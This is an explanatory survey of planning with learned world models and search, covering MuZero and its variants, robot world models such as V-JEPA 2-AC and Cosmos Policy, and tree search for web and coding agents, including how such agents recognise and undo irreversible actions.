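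He and colleagues also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error on it. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the policies that the same agents followed later. This limits how much a search can improve the agent, because a much better policy will usually differ from the current one, and the model's estimates are least reliable for such policies.

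To isolate the model's contribution to planning, He and colleagues removed the learned value function and scored each leaf by taking random actions from there inside the model. They ran this search with the learned model and with the exact one, testing each with the policy prior and with equal priors for all actions. With equal priors, the learned model supported some planning in Cart Pole, though far less than the exact model did, and none in Lunar Lander or Breakout.

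The policy prior helped considerably. With it, searching in the learned model beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but the improvement was much smaller than with the exact model. In Breakout, the search never beat the policy alone. He and colleagues found that in Cart Pole, the model's errors were smaller on search trajectories guided by the prior. In MuZero, the prior therefore saves time, as it does in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search among actions whose consequences the model predicts well.

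This test was harder on the model than normal play. With the value function, the same agents did much better using search than sampling moves from the policy. Some of that benefit must come from the value function, but He and colleagues could not say how much. They suspect the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by helping it discover better ones.

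### Why play stays strong

Guei and colleagues asked how MuZero can play so well with a model like this. They trained it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture. The decoded boards were clear after a few predicted steps and blurred after twenty. The Atari pictures got worse faster, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout were often missing or blurred.

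In Go, however, averaging made up for much of this. Errors in single value estimates grew with the number of predicted steps, but some estimates were too high and others too low, so the average over a line of 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single estimate. The AlphaZero preprint had offered such cancellation as an untested explanation for AlphaZero's strength. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in one direction, but they stayed within a narrow range and the agent still played almost perfectly.

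The Gomoku trees also contained impossible continuations, in which a player put a stone on an occupied point or play went on after one side had won. The boards decoded from these continuations were blurry, but the values still matched the actual winner for about ten steps past the end of the game, so these branches seldom misled the search.

The search could tolerate only a limited amount of error. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. The networks were small and had trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so in larger systems search may start to hurt performance at a different number of simulations.

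### Where planning helps

If the policy learns what the search finds, most of the benefit of search should come during training. The eight-task study by Hamrick and colleagues supports this. Agents that used search throughout training, both to choose moves and to compute learning targets, but then played without it reached a median of 90.3% of the full system's score. Looking only two steps ahead during training still produced reasonably strong policies, even in 9×9 Go and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be impossible to undo.

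Searching more at test time did not help overall. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number (50 or fewer on these tasks, which excluded Go). Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator raised scores by only about two points. Hamrick and colleagues kept the learned value function, whose errors limit a search with either model. He and colleagues found a large gap between learned and exact models, but they had removed the value function, so their search depended entirely on the model.

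The errors in the value function showed up when Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly and ignores the policy prior. Scores collapsed, even with the exact simulator. The value function had learned from states the policy tends to reach, and its estimates were poor for states reached by unlikely actions.

Search did not make up for missing experience either. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching in the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and lowered them beyond that. Searching with the exact simulator raised scores more, but they levelled off well below the score of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

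### Learning from less play

The original paper also introduced MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that needs less game data. It searches stored positions again with the latest network, which yields better training targets without any new play. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of what standard MuZero used, it reached a median score of 731%.

*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) introduced MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero that learns entirely from recorded play. It was trained on 200 million frames from each of 46 Atari games, played by an older learning program called DQN. It equalled or beat DQN in 44 of the games. Its median score was 265.3% on the benchmark's scale, compared with about 54% for a network that only imitated the recorded actions. When it played from its policy alone, without search,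 it still reached 203.2%.

The same study covered simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, so a search cannot list them all. The policy proposes a sample of actions, and the search compares only those. At first the policy would almost never have proposed the actions in the recorded data, so the search could not have learned from them. The researchers had to add the recorded action to the sample, with a prior of 25%. MuZero Unplugged did best on the difficult robots with many joints. On a simple pole-balancing task with only 40 recorded episodes, it overfitted and scored 343, while two older methods scored above 850.

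Search may not be the best use of such a model, however. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced the tree search with a single predicted step, used to estimate how much better one action is than another. This beat MuZero Unplugged by 43% on the offline Atari benchmark and reached a given score in one hour instead of 17.8. The motivation was a suspicion that tree search would do badly where the stored data covers few situations or the environment is random. The one-step method stayed stable even with an inaccurate model.

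EfficientZero reduces the amount of play itself. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, allowed it 400,000 frames per game, about two hours, on 26 Atari games. It reached a median of 109.0% of the human score, and MuZero reached 22.7% on the same data. Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero:

- Training also compares each predicted hidden state with the one that the representation function computes from the real next screen.
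- The model predicts the running total of rewards instead of the reward at each step. In Pong it is easy to see that a player who stands still will lose the point, but hard to say at exactly which step.
- Older recordings come from a weaker policy, so the program uses fewer of their recorded rewards and runs a fresh search from the point where it stops.

The comparison of hidden states mattered most. Without it, the mean score fell from 194.3% to 88.1%, and a decoder could no longer reconstruct the screen from predicted states. This qualifies the case for value equivalence. Rewards, values and search results seem to be enough to train a model from billions of frames, but they are not enough with two hours of play, and training the model to predict the next hidden state then helps.

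| System | Play per game | Games | Median score (human = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion frames (10.6 years) | 57 | 2,041% |
| MuZero Reanalyze, 2019 | 200 million frames (39 days) | 57 | 731% |
| MuZero with reanalysis, 2021 | 20 million frames (4 days) | 57 | 127% |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 frames (2 hours) | 26 | 109% |
| MuZero on the same data | 400,000 frames (2 hours) | 26 | 23% |

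Two hours of practice is realistic for a physical robot. But EfficientZero still needs an automatic score and a game it can lose and restart any number of times.

### Chance events, video compression and recent work

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns a single next state for each action. This can lead to bad decisions when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent gives up 6 points to enter a game, and then a coin is flipped. Claiming gains 10 points after heads but loses 10 after tails, so the agent should decline after tails. Good play earns an average of 5 points from the coin flip, so entering loses 1 point overall. But an agent that plays the second step well claims only after heads, so every claim in its records earned 10 points. A deterministic model trained on these records predicts that entering and then claiming yields 10 − 6 = 4 points, and the search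 chooses to enter.

One remedy is to make the coin flip a separate step in the tree, with a branch for each result. Stochastic MuZero, introduced by Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2021), extends MuZero to random environments in this way. Ordinary MuZero can still handle a little randomness. In the 2021 study of reanalysis, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced a quarter of the agent's actions in Atari games with a repeat of the previous action, and MuZero's median score fell only from 742% to 693%.

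Outside games, Amol Mandhane and colleagues applied MuZero to video compression in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022). VP9 is a video format, and rate control decides how much data to use for each part of a video. The task shares most of the features that made Atari suitable. An encoder can compress the same video any number of times without harm, and a program can measure the file size and picture quality. The encoder could in principle serve as the simulator, but running it for every branch of a search would presumably be slow, so there is reason to learn a model even where an exact one exists. Guei and colleagues mention one other application outside games, the allocation of computer memory, where trials are also easy to run.

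Work since 2025 has mostly kept MuZero's search and changed the model. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses the same search and selection rule in a single model for many tasks. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) introduces COMET, which divides the hidden state into slots for the objects in a scene. This might help with the small moving objects that were missing from the decoded Atari screens.

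## Robots that plan by predicting what they will see

MuZero learned its model from an enormous number of games that were scored automatically. A robot arm can't collect data on that scale, because every attempt takes real time and someone has to reset the objects afterwards. But the internet holds millions of hours of video of objects and people in motion, and several research groups now train world models on such video and add a small amount of robot data. The robot can then compare possible movements by predicting what its camera would see after each one.

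### V-JEPA 2-AC

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2-AC, built at Meta. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, an approach that Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, proposed in 2022. AC stands for action-conditioned.

Training has two stages. The first uses more than a million hours of internet video and no information about actions. The program hides patches of a clip, and an encoder network turns the rest into a latent representation, much like MuZero's hidden state. A second network, the predictor, then predicts the representation of the hidden patches rather than their pixels. The targets come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which keeps the networks from giving every clip the same representation.

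For the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection. In these recordings, people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control, and some attempts fail. The training used no rewards or task labels. The predictor receives the representation of the current frame, the state of the gripper and an action, and predicts the representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. An action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. For part of the training, the researchers fed the predictor's output back in for a second step, to limit compounding errors.

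MuZero's model has to get only rewards and values right. This model contains no information about any task, so the task has to come from a photograph of the desired result. To choose a movement, the system goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into representations z and z_g.
2. The planner draws random sequences of T actions, and the predictor P computes the representation that each would lead to, starting from z and the gripper state s.
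3. Each sequence gets a score, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted representation and the goal: ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁. Lower is better.
4. The planner refines the sequences with the cross-entropy method for ten rounds.
5. The arm executes the first action, and the system replans from a new camera image.

In the experiments with reported timings, the planner looked only one action ahead and drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. It therefore made 8,000 predictions to choose a movement of at most about 13 cm. The researchers capped the movement because larger ones are rare in the training data.

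The predictions can be rough. In one reaching task the gripper was about 10 cm from its goal, and the best-scoring action moved it in the right direction but only about 5 cm. Replanning corrected most of this error, and in three such tasks the gripper ended within 4 cm of the goal.

Such a short search cannot reveal that the arm must grasp an object before moving it. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers therefore did the long-range planning in advance by supplying three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system worked toward the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

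Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that do not appear in the Droid recordings, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, an open-source policy that other researchers had trained on over a million robot trajectories. They fine-tuned Octo on Droid to imitate the recorded actions that led to a given goal image. They ran ten trials of each system per task in each lab.

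| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The differences on the cup tasks are too large to be due to chance, even with 20 trials. But Octo dates from 2024, and stronger direct policies existed by 2025. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one. The model has to infer from a single image which way the arm will move for a given command, and this is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view.

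The V-JEPA 2 paper also tests the same kind of search in the second lab with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip company NVIDIA. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took 4 minutes per action and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, although V-JEPA 2-AC tried ten times as many candidates. At 18 actions, a pick-and-place task takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of reaching trials but in none of the pick-and-place trials, where V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% with the cup and 50% with the box. Some of the gap in success rates may come from Cosmos's smaller search rather than from worse predictions.

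### Adding search to a trained robot policy

V-JEPA 2-AC has no policy, so its search starts from random movements. A policy can narrow the choice to a few sensible candidates, as AlphaZero's network does. In *Cosmos Policy*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this on ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned a later Cosmos video model on 185 demonstrations of four tasks, including folding a shirt and putting candy into a ziploc bag. The network takes the camera images, the joint angles and a written instruction. It generates the next two seconds of movement, the camera images that should follow, and a value that estimates how well the task will go from there.

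Without search, the robot can execute the movement the network proposes and ignore the network's other outputs. With search, the network proposes eight movements, and a second copy of it predicts the resulting images three times for each. The copy then estimates the value of each prediction five times, which gives 15 estimates per movement. The program checks whether most of these estimates indicate success or failure and averages only those in the majority. The robot carries out the movement with the highest average in full, so the search is one level deep.

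The second copy was necessary because successful demonstrations contain almost no mistakes. A model trained on them alone could predict that the gripper would keep hold of the bag's slider when it actually slipped off. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the second copy on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, and left the policy unchanged.

On the two hardest tasks, with deliberately difficult starting positions, search raised the average share of the task that the robot completed by 12.5 percentage points over the policy alone. The policy had not learned from the 648 attempts, so the gain reflects extra data as well as search. A variant that estimated each movement's value directly, without predicting images, had the same data and did worse, so the predicted images seem to have helped. The search took 4.9 seconds on eight H100 graphics processors, compared with 0.95 seconds on one for the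 policy alone, or about 40 times the computation for each two-second movement.

*Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper search. Its method, QWM, adds a tree search to ordinary Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. From the current state, the policy proposes N actions, and the world model predicts K next states for each. QWM repeats this from every predicted state down to depth D. With N = K = 8, the full tree has 64 states after one step, 4,096 after two and almost 17 million after four. QWM therefore keeps only the most promising paths, and only one in the main experiments.

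Each candidate action gets the score

½ [ Q(s, a) + r + λ V(s′) ]

Here r is the predicted reward, s′ is the predicted next state, and V(s′) is a value computed in the same way one level further down. The first term doesn't depend on the world model, so errors in the model can distort only the rest. The factor λ further reduces the influence of these errors. In the tests, λ worked best at about 0.2. At that setting, an estimate two steps ahead has at most 4% of the weight of the current one, and an estimate four steps ahead has at most 0.2%. A depth of two worked best overall. The settings for the main experiments list a depth of four, but with these weights the lower levels should rarely change the choice.

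Dong and colleagues report the gain from search as learning curves, so there is no single number to compare with the 12.5 points. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the robot learned faster with search than with the same algorithm without it. The gains were largest on the harder tasks, such as assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. Searching both while collecting training data and in the final tests helped most consistently. Very large numbers of candidates sometimes made results worse, as one would expect if a wider search finds more overestimated actions.

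QWM was also tested on five simulated tasks with camera images, using a fine-tuned video model with five billion parameters. Because of computing limits, the search was used only during data collection, but it still improved learning overall. None of these experiments used a physical robot.

### Training inside the model

As in MBPO, a world model can also be used to train a policy that then acts without search. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents learn this way. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap (2025), presents one of them, Dreamer 4. All the prediction happens during training, so the method suits robots that can't wait five seconds between movements.

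Dong and colleagues object that a policy trained mostly on a model's predictions learns the model's errors, and that this gets worse with longer tasks and more complex images. Those errors stay in the policy until someone retrains it, whereas an error in a search affects one decision, which the robot can try to correct when it gets the next camera image. Some projects from 2026 reduce this problem by repeatedly running the policy on real tasks, correcting the model with the results, and generating new practice data from the corrected model.

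The experiments on QWM don't settle which approach is better. Two methods that learn partly from model predictions, TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2, succeeded only on the easiest task, lifting an object, within the reported training time. But both also search when they act, and the experiments did not include Dreamer.

### Realistic video and success at tasks

Researchers usually judge video models by how realistic or physically plausible their output looks. A closed-loop test instead measures whether an agent acting on the predictions completes its task. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes this test as closer to what a robot needs, because compounding errors can break control.

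*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen image and video models as world models in simulated environments. A policy proposed several plans, the world model generated what the agent would see under each, and a scoring step picked one. The table compares the policy alone with the best result with any world model.

| Task | Policy alone | With world model |
|---|---|---|
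| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the spot where a photo was taken | 35.4% | 48.6% |
| Answer questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Manipulate objects, vision-language policy | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Manipulate objects, 3D diffusion policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

The first three tasks mostly require predicting how a still room looks from another position. Manipulation also requires predicting contact, and there the vision-language policy gained only two percentage points, or about four more successes in 200 episodes. None of the five video models without extra training improved on that policy. The weaker 3D diffusion policy gained much more, but only reached the level of the vision-language policy without a world model.

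Success on the recognition task rose with controllability, which measures how closely the predicted view matches the one the action actually produces. Attractive video did not reliably lead to success. Training on recordings labelled with actions helped. With it, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 61.0% on recognition, ahead of a much larger model without it at 59.5%. However, the best score came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model that takes only text instructions and had no extra training.

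More search also raised success on recognition, from 53.4% to 61.0% when the small model generated 11 futures per episode instead of 3. Tian and colleagues found that planners began to exploit errors in their models at thousands of candidates. The searches here were far smaller, so they don't show how far the improvement would continue.

Newer benchmarks have produced similar results. In *WorldArena* (Shang et al., 2026), the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed only limited improvement on robot-specific measures. *World Reasoning Arena* (PAN Team, 2026) found that visual quality alone was not enough to improve planning. It also ranked the PAN Team's own model, PAN, as the most balanced, so that ranking needs independent confirmation.

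### Latent planning or direct policies

According to Assran and colleagues, LeCun argues for latent prediction because much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. A video generator has to produce every blade of grass in a field, while a latent model can leave out the grass and represent what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. The latent model can learn this from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than robot recordings. A robot that plans with it may be able to handle situations for which nobody has recorded a demonstration. Latent prediction also takes little enough compute to run thousands of times per decision, as the comparison with Cosmos shows.

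The weak point is that the encoder learns what to keep before anyone specifies a task. If it drops a detail that matters, such as whether a finger is inside the rim of a cup, the search can't take that detail into account. The distance to the goal can also be a poor score, as Zhang and Li found on Push-T.

The best argument for direct policies is probably their results. π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. It scored 88.6 out of 100 on the four ALOHA tasks, and Cosmos Policy without search scored 93.6. A policy can also benefit from prediction without searching. One version of Cosmos Policy learned to generate future images along with its movements but never used them when acting. It succeeded in 62.5% of trials on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and when Kim and colleagues removed the images from its training, success fell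 to 44.4%. This also weakens the case against generating images, since learning to do so appears to have improved the policy.

However, these policies had demonstrations of the same tasks on the same robot, while V-JEPA 2-AC had no data from either of the labs where it worked. The reply is therefore strongest for tasks that people can demonstrate in advance, and there is little evidence either way for unfamiliar settings. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 benchmarks and found only 11 that explicitly compare a direct policy with one based on a world model. Only four turn predictions into executed actions. The paper concludes that researchers can't yet say whether prediction gives robots an advantage, or for which skills.

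### Contact, hidden objects, goals and delay

Contact is hard to predict because tiny differences decide the outcome. A millimetre can determine whether the gripper holds the ziploc bag's slider or loses it. Friction and how easily soft materials deform also matter, and a camera shows neither directly. Zhang and colleagues found that video models often miss such details and generate movements that violate physics. Predicting several outcomes per movement, as Cosmos Policy does, can reveal that a grasp is risky, but only if the model has learned from failed grasps.

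ALOHA's arms also often block its cameras' view of the bag, which is one reason Kim and colleagues collected 143 more attempts at that task. Their network receives only the current images, so an object hidden behind an arm is missing from its input. A memory of earlier images should help, but video models still have limited ways to store one. Zhang and colleagues instead tried giving their models a 360-degree view of the surroundings, with inconsistent results.

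A photograph can't specify every goal. It can show a bolt in its hole but not whether the bolt is tight, and it can't express a requirement to keep away from a wet painting on the way. It also specifies too much, because the distance to the goal image covers the whole scene, including objects whose position doesn't matter. Someone has to produce the image, too. To test V-JEPA 2 on household tasks, the PAN Team edited pictures of the starting scene to show what success might look like. Cosmos Policy avoids goal images by taking written instructions and learning a value function, but training that function requires recorded attempts that someone has scored.

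Delay rules out many tasks. A robot can take 16 seconds to plan each movement when it is handling a cup on a table, but a robot that is walking or catching a ball has to react at once. On the kitchen tasks, a faster setting of Cosmos Policy without search produced each series of movements in 0.16 seconds and succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% at the normal setting. Assran and colleagues suggest several ways to speed up their planner, including using more hardware and considering fewer candidates. They also propose training a policy inside the world model and starting the search from the policy's output, which would combine Dreamer's method with search at decision time.

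## Agents that search by acting and going back

A web agent can sometimes click, look at the page that comes up, and go back if the page is no use, instead of predicting what the click will do. The real website produces the next state, so that state is exact and the search has no world-model errors to exploit. But every branch the agent tries is a real action, so the method works only as long as the agent can return to where it was.

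### Tree search on test websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tested this kind of search on two benchmarks made of working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. WebArena has 812 tasks, and VisualWebArena has 910 that also require the agent to understand images, such as finding the cheapest red Toyota below $2,000. The policy is a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, that reads the current page and proposes an action.

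The method is a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising page found so far. The program keeps a list of pages to examine and repeats four steps:

1. It takes the page with the highest score off the list and returns the browser to it.
2. GPT-4o looks at screenshots of the path to this page and judges whether the task is complete (1 point), on the way to success (0.5) or neither (0). The average of 20 such judgements is the page's value.
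3. If the value reaches a set threshold, or if the program has examined 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page it has found.
4. Otherwise the program samples 20 proposals for the next action and executes the five most frequent ones. It adds the resulting pages to the list, each with the score of the page it came from.

The browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position, so the program returns to a page by resetting the environment and replaying the actions that led there. Each visit this way to a page five clicks deep takes a reset and five clicks. New pages start with a borrowed score because scoring each one immediately would require going back and forth more often.

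| Benchmark | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

All these agents could take at most five actions. Without search, GPT-4o reached 19.8% on VisualWebArena when allowed 30 actions, so giving the agent more actions helped less than letting it go back.

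On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, success rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% when the agent could search up to 5 pages and 37.0% with up to 20. Most of the gain came from shallow search. With five actions per page and the 20-page limit, looking one step ahead gave 32.0%, two steps 35.0%, three steps 35.5% and five steps 37.0%. The quality of the judge mattered about as much as depth. Success was 28.5% when GPT-4o judged each page once instead of 20 times, and 43.5% when the search used the benchmark's own evaluation of each page. Even with this perfect judge, the search failed on more than half the tasks because it never reached a page that solved them.

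Koh and colleagues also let the agent make several complete attempts and used the same judge to pick the best. The success rate levelled off at about 30%. Tree search did better because it could abandon a bad path early, but it needs up to 20 times as many language model calls as an agent without search.

Other systems have since surpassed these scores. On Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard, updated in May 2026, WebTactix ranks first with 74.3%, close to the human rate of 78.2%, and Koh and colleagues' agent ranks 27th. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes the third-placed system, which scored 71.2%, and attributes its results to stored knowledge about particular websites and to summaries that keep long tasks on course. The entries use different models and software, so the ranking can't show how much search would add to a current agent.

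*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 web applications, leaves agents more room to improve. The best agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each solved 62.3% of the tasks. WebArena-Pro restores every application to a saved state before each task, whereas WebArena and VisualWebArena keep the changes an agent has made, so a comment posted during one task can still be there in the next.

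WebArena's automatic evaluator also makes mistakes. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), people reviewed the runs it had marked as failures on a 165-task subset, which raised GPT 5.5's scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

### Monte Carlo tree search in a shop and a code repository

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, uses MCTS in place of best-first search. It has no network that assigns a probability to every possible action, so it samples several actions from the language model and scores the state that each one leads to:

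V = λ × (the model's own rating) + (1 − λ) × (self-consistency)

Self-consistency is higher for actions that the model proposes repeatedly, so it partly serves as a policy prior. LATS continues each trial to the end of the task, where the environment returns a score. After a failure, the model writes a short analysis of its mistakes and reads it in later trials.

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. On 50 shopping instructions, an ordinary step-by-step agent bought a fully suitable product 28% of the time. Taking the best of 30 independent attempts raised this to 32%, and LATS with 30 trials reached 38%. LATS's lead over independent attempts was therefore only three tasks.

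A trial in WebShop ends with a purchase, which the simulated shop scores. In a real shop, the same search could buy up to 30 products to find the right one, and nobody would score the purchases. Zhou and colleagues point out that a language model can return to any earlier point in a text by copying everything before it. They acknowledge that LATS also assumes the agent can restore earlier states of its environment, which some environments may not allow.

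Software is a better fit, because a program can copy a repository, the folder holding a project's code, and restore it exactly. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) uses this to run MCTS over the steps of fixing a bug. It stores versions of the code in a tree, much as the version-control program Git does, and can resume from any of them. A language model rates each state and explains its rating, and the agent reads the explanation when it returns to the previous state and tries again.

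On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports, search raised the share of issues solved with all five language models tested. GPT-4o's share rose from 25.7% to 31.0%, and the average relative gain was 23%. The agent without search made only one attempt, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the tree search itself.

The agent can run the project's existing tests and write new ones, but it cannot see the tests that decide whether it has fixed the bug. In one case the agent stopped too early after its own tests passed. The rating model identified cases that those tests might have missed and gave the state a low score. On the next try the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then repaired the code.

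When the search had produced at least one correct fix, the ratings identified it 73% of the time. A debate between several copies of the model raised this to 84%. Even the hidden tests can accept a wrong fix, as Stroebl and colleagues found with shorter programs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that a substantial share of the solutions counted as correct on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or leaked training data.

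### Four kinds of action

A repository, a test website and a simulated shop are all easy to restore. To see how far such a search could go elsewhere, it helps to sort actions by what it takes to reverse them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish four kinds:

- Actions without side effects, such as reading a file or loading a web page, leave nothing to undo. (Zhai and colleagues call them idempotent.)
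- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file restores the previous state.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, usually at a cost. An example is cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Deleting the only copy of a file is an example.

The categories come from older work on databases, where a long transaction may have to compensate for its finished steps if a later one fails. Zhai and colleagues apply them to users who change their minds halfway through a task. A search that abandons a branch likewise has to remove the effects of the actions taken on it.

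Take the flight-booking agent again, and suppose it also has to tell the traveller's client about the move from Tuesday to Thursday. The task then includes all four kinds of action:

| Step | Kind | What going back takes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Thursday flights and read the fare rules | No side effects | Nothing |
| Put a flight in the basket, draft the message | Reversible | Empty the basket, delete the draft |
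| Buy a Thursday ticket with a $60 cancellation fee | Compensable | Cancel and lose $60 |
| Send the client the new date | Irreversible once the client has acted on it | Not possible |

The tree can branch freely through the first two rows. The agent can bring four flight bookings to the payment page, compare the total prices and return to the best one at no charge. If it bought all four tickets to see what came next and then cancelled three, it would lose $180. The agent therefore has to stop searching at the payment page and commit to one branch. After the purchase, it can start a new search from there.

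The order of the remaining steps matters too. If the agent cancels the Tuesday ticket first and the Thursday flight then sells out, the traveller has no flight at all. Buying the Thursday ticket first ties up more money for a while but keeps the old ticket as a fallback. The agent should send the message last, once it knows the new booking is confirmed.

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. That works if the client hasn't yet read the email, but it is too late if the client has already given the Tuesday appointment to someone else. An action's class can therefore change over time, and the agent may not be able to see when it does.

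The search also has to stop just where more information would be valuable. The payment page doesn't show whether the airline will accept the card or add a charge for luggage. To look further without paying, the agent would have to predict the next page. Koh and colleagues suggest training a world model to do this, and the WebDreamer system uses a language model.

### Recognising the point of no return

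An agent can stop in time only if it recognises a consequential action before taking it. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) adds this check to a tree search for the web. Before the agent acts, simple rules flag most buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive because they may change stored data. The rules treat links and buttons such as "back" or "search" as safe. The search tends to try safe actions before flagged ones.

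After the action, WebOperator checks which requests the browser sent to the server. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it. If the action changed stored data, WebOperator discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root of the tree. In the trip example, this is the fresh start after buying the ticket.

Only about 37% of the flagged actions were destructive. The false alarms mainly delay useful actions. Missing a destructive action is more serious because the second check comes after the damage. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may fail on unusual pages.

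WebOperator also goes back more carefully than Koh and colleagues' agent. It jumps to the nearest page it can reload from its address, then replays the remaining steps in a second browser tab. Before each step, it compares the page with a stored copy and stops the replay if they differ. But both tabs use the same server, so this protects the page the agent is working on but not the data on the server.

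Dihan and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time on 155 WebArena tasks, all with GPT-4o. Converted into numbers of tasks, their success rates are:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step agent | 74 |
| With better and more varied proposals, no tree search | 85 |
| With simple tree search added | 80 |
| With handling of destructive actions and page checkpoints | 80 |
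| With a rule that weighs safety and progress in choosing actions | 91 |
| With replay in a second tab | 93 |

With simple tree search, the agent solved five fewer tasks, a difference that could be chance. Improving the proposals added eleven solved tasks, and the full search then solved eight more than the best version without a tree. The full system solved 54.6% of all 812 WebArena tasks and went back at least once in about 40% of its successes.

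### Snapshots, staged commits and undo

Engineers can also make more actions reversible with snapshots. A snapshot saves the complete state of a computer environment, including files and running programs, so an agent can return to it without replaying earlier actions. General snapshot tools have existed for years, and *AgentRewind* (2026) describes DeltaBox, a newer one built for AI agents.

Restoring only the computer can confuse the agent, because its notes may still include a folder that the restore removed. AgentRewind therefore restores the agent's working text together with the environment and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) similarly drops claims that were true only on the abandoned branch and keeps lessons that remain valid, such as that a program needs a certain setting to start.

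A snapshot can restore only what is inside the environment. Restoring a laptop, for example, doesn't recall an email that has already been sent. For actions with effects outside the environment, a staged commit separates preparation from execution, so the agent can revise everything up to the final step. Shopping baskets and email drafts already work this way.

*MemTX* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's beliefs. The agent first records new conclusions as tentative, and a gate blocks irreversible actions until the agent has committed or dropped them. Reversible actions pass without this check. In the paper's example, the agent can't issue a refund while its conclusion that the customer is entitled to one is still tentative. If it commits a wrong conclusion, it can still issue a wrong refund.

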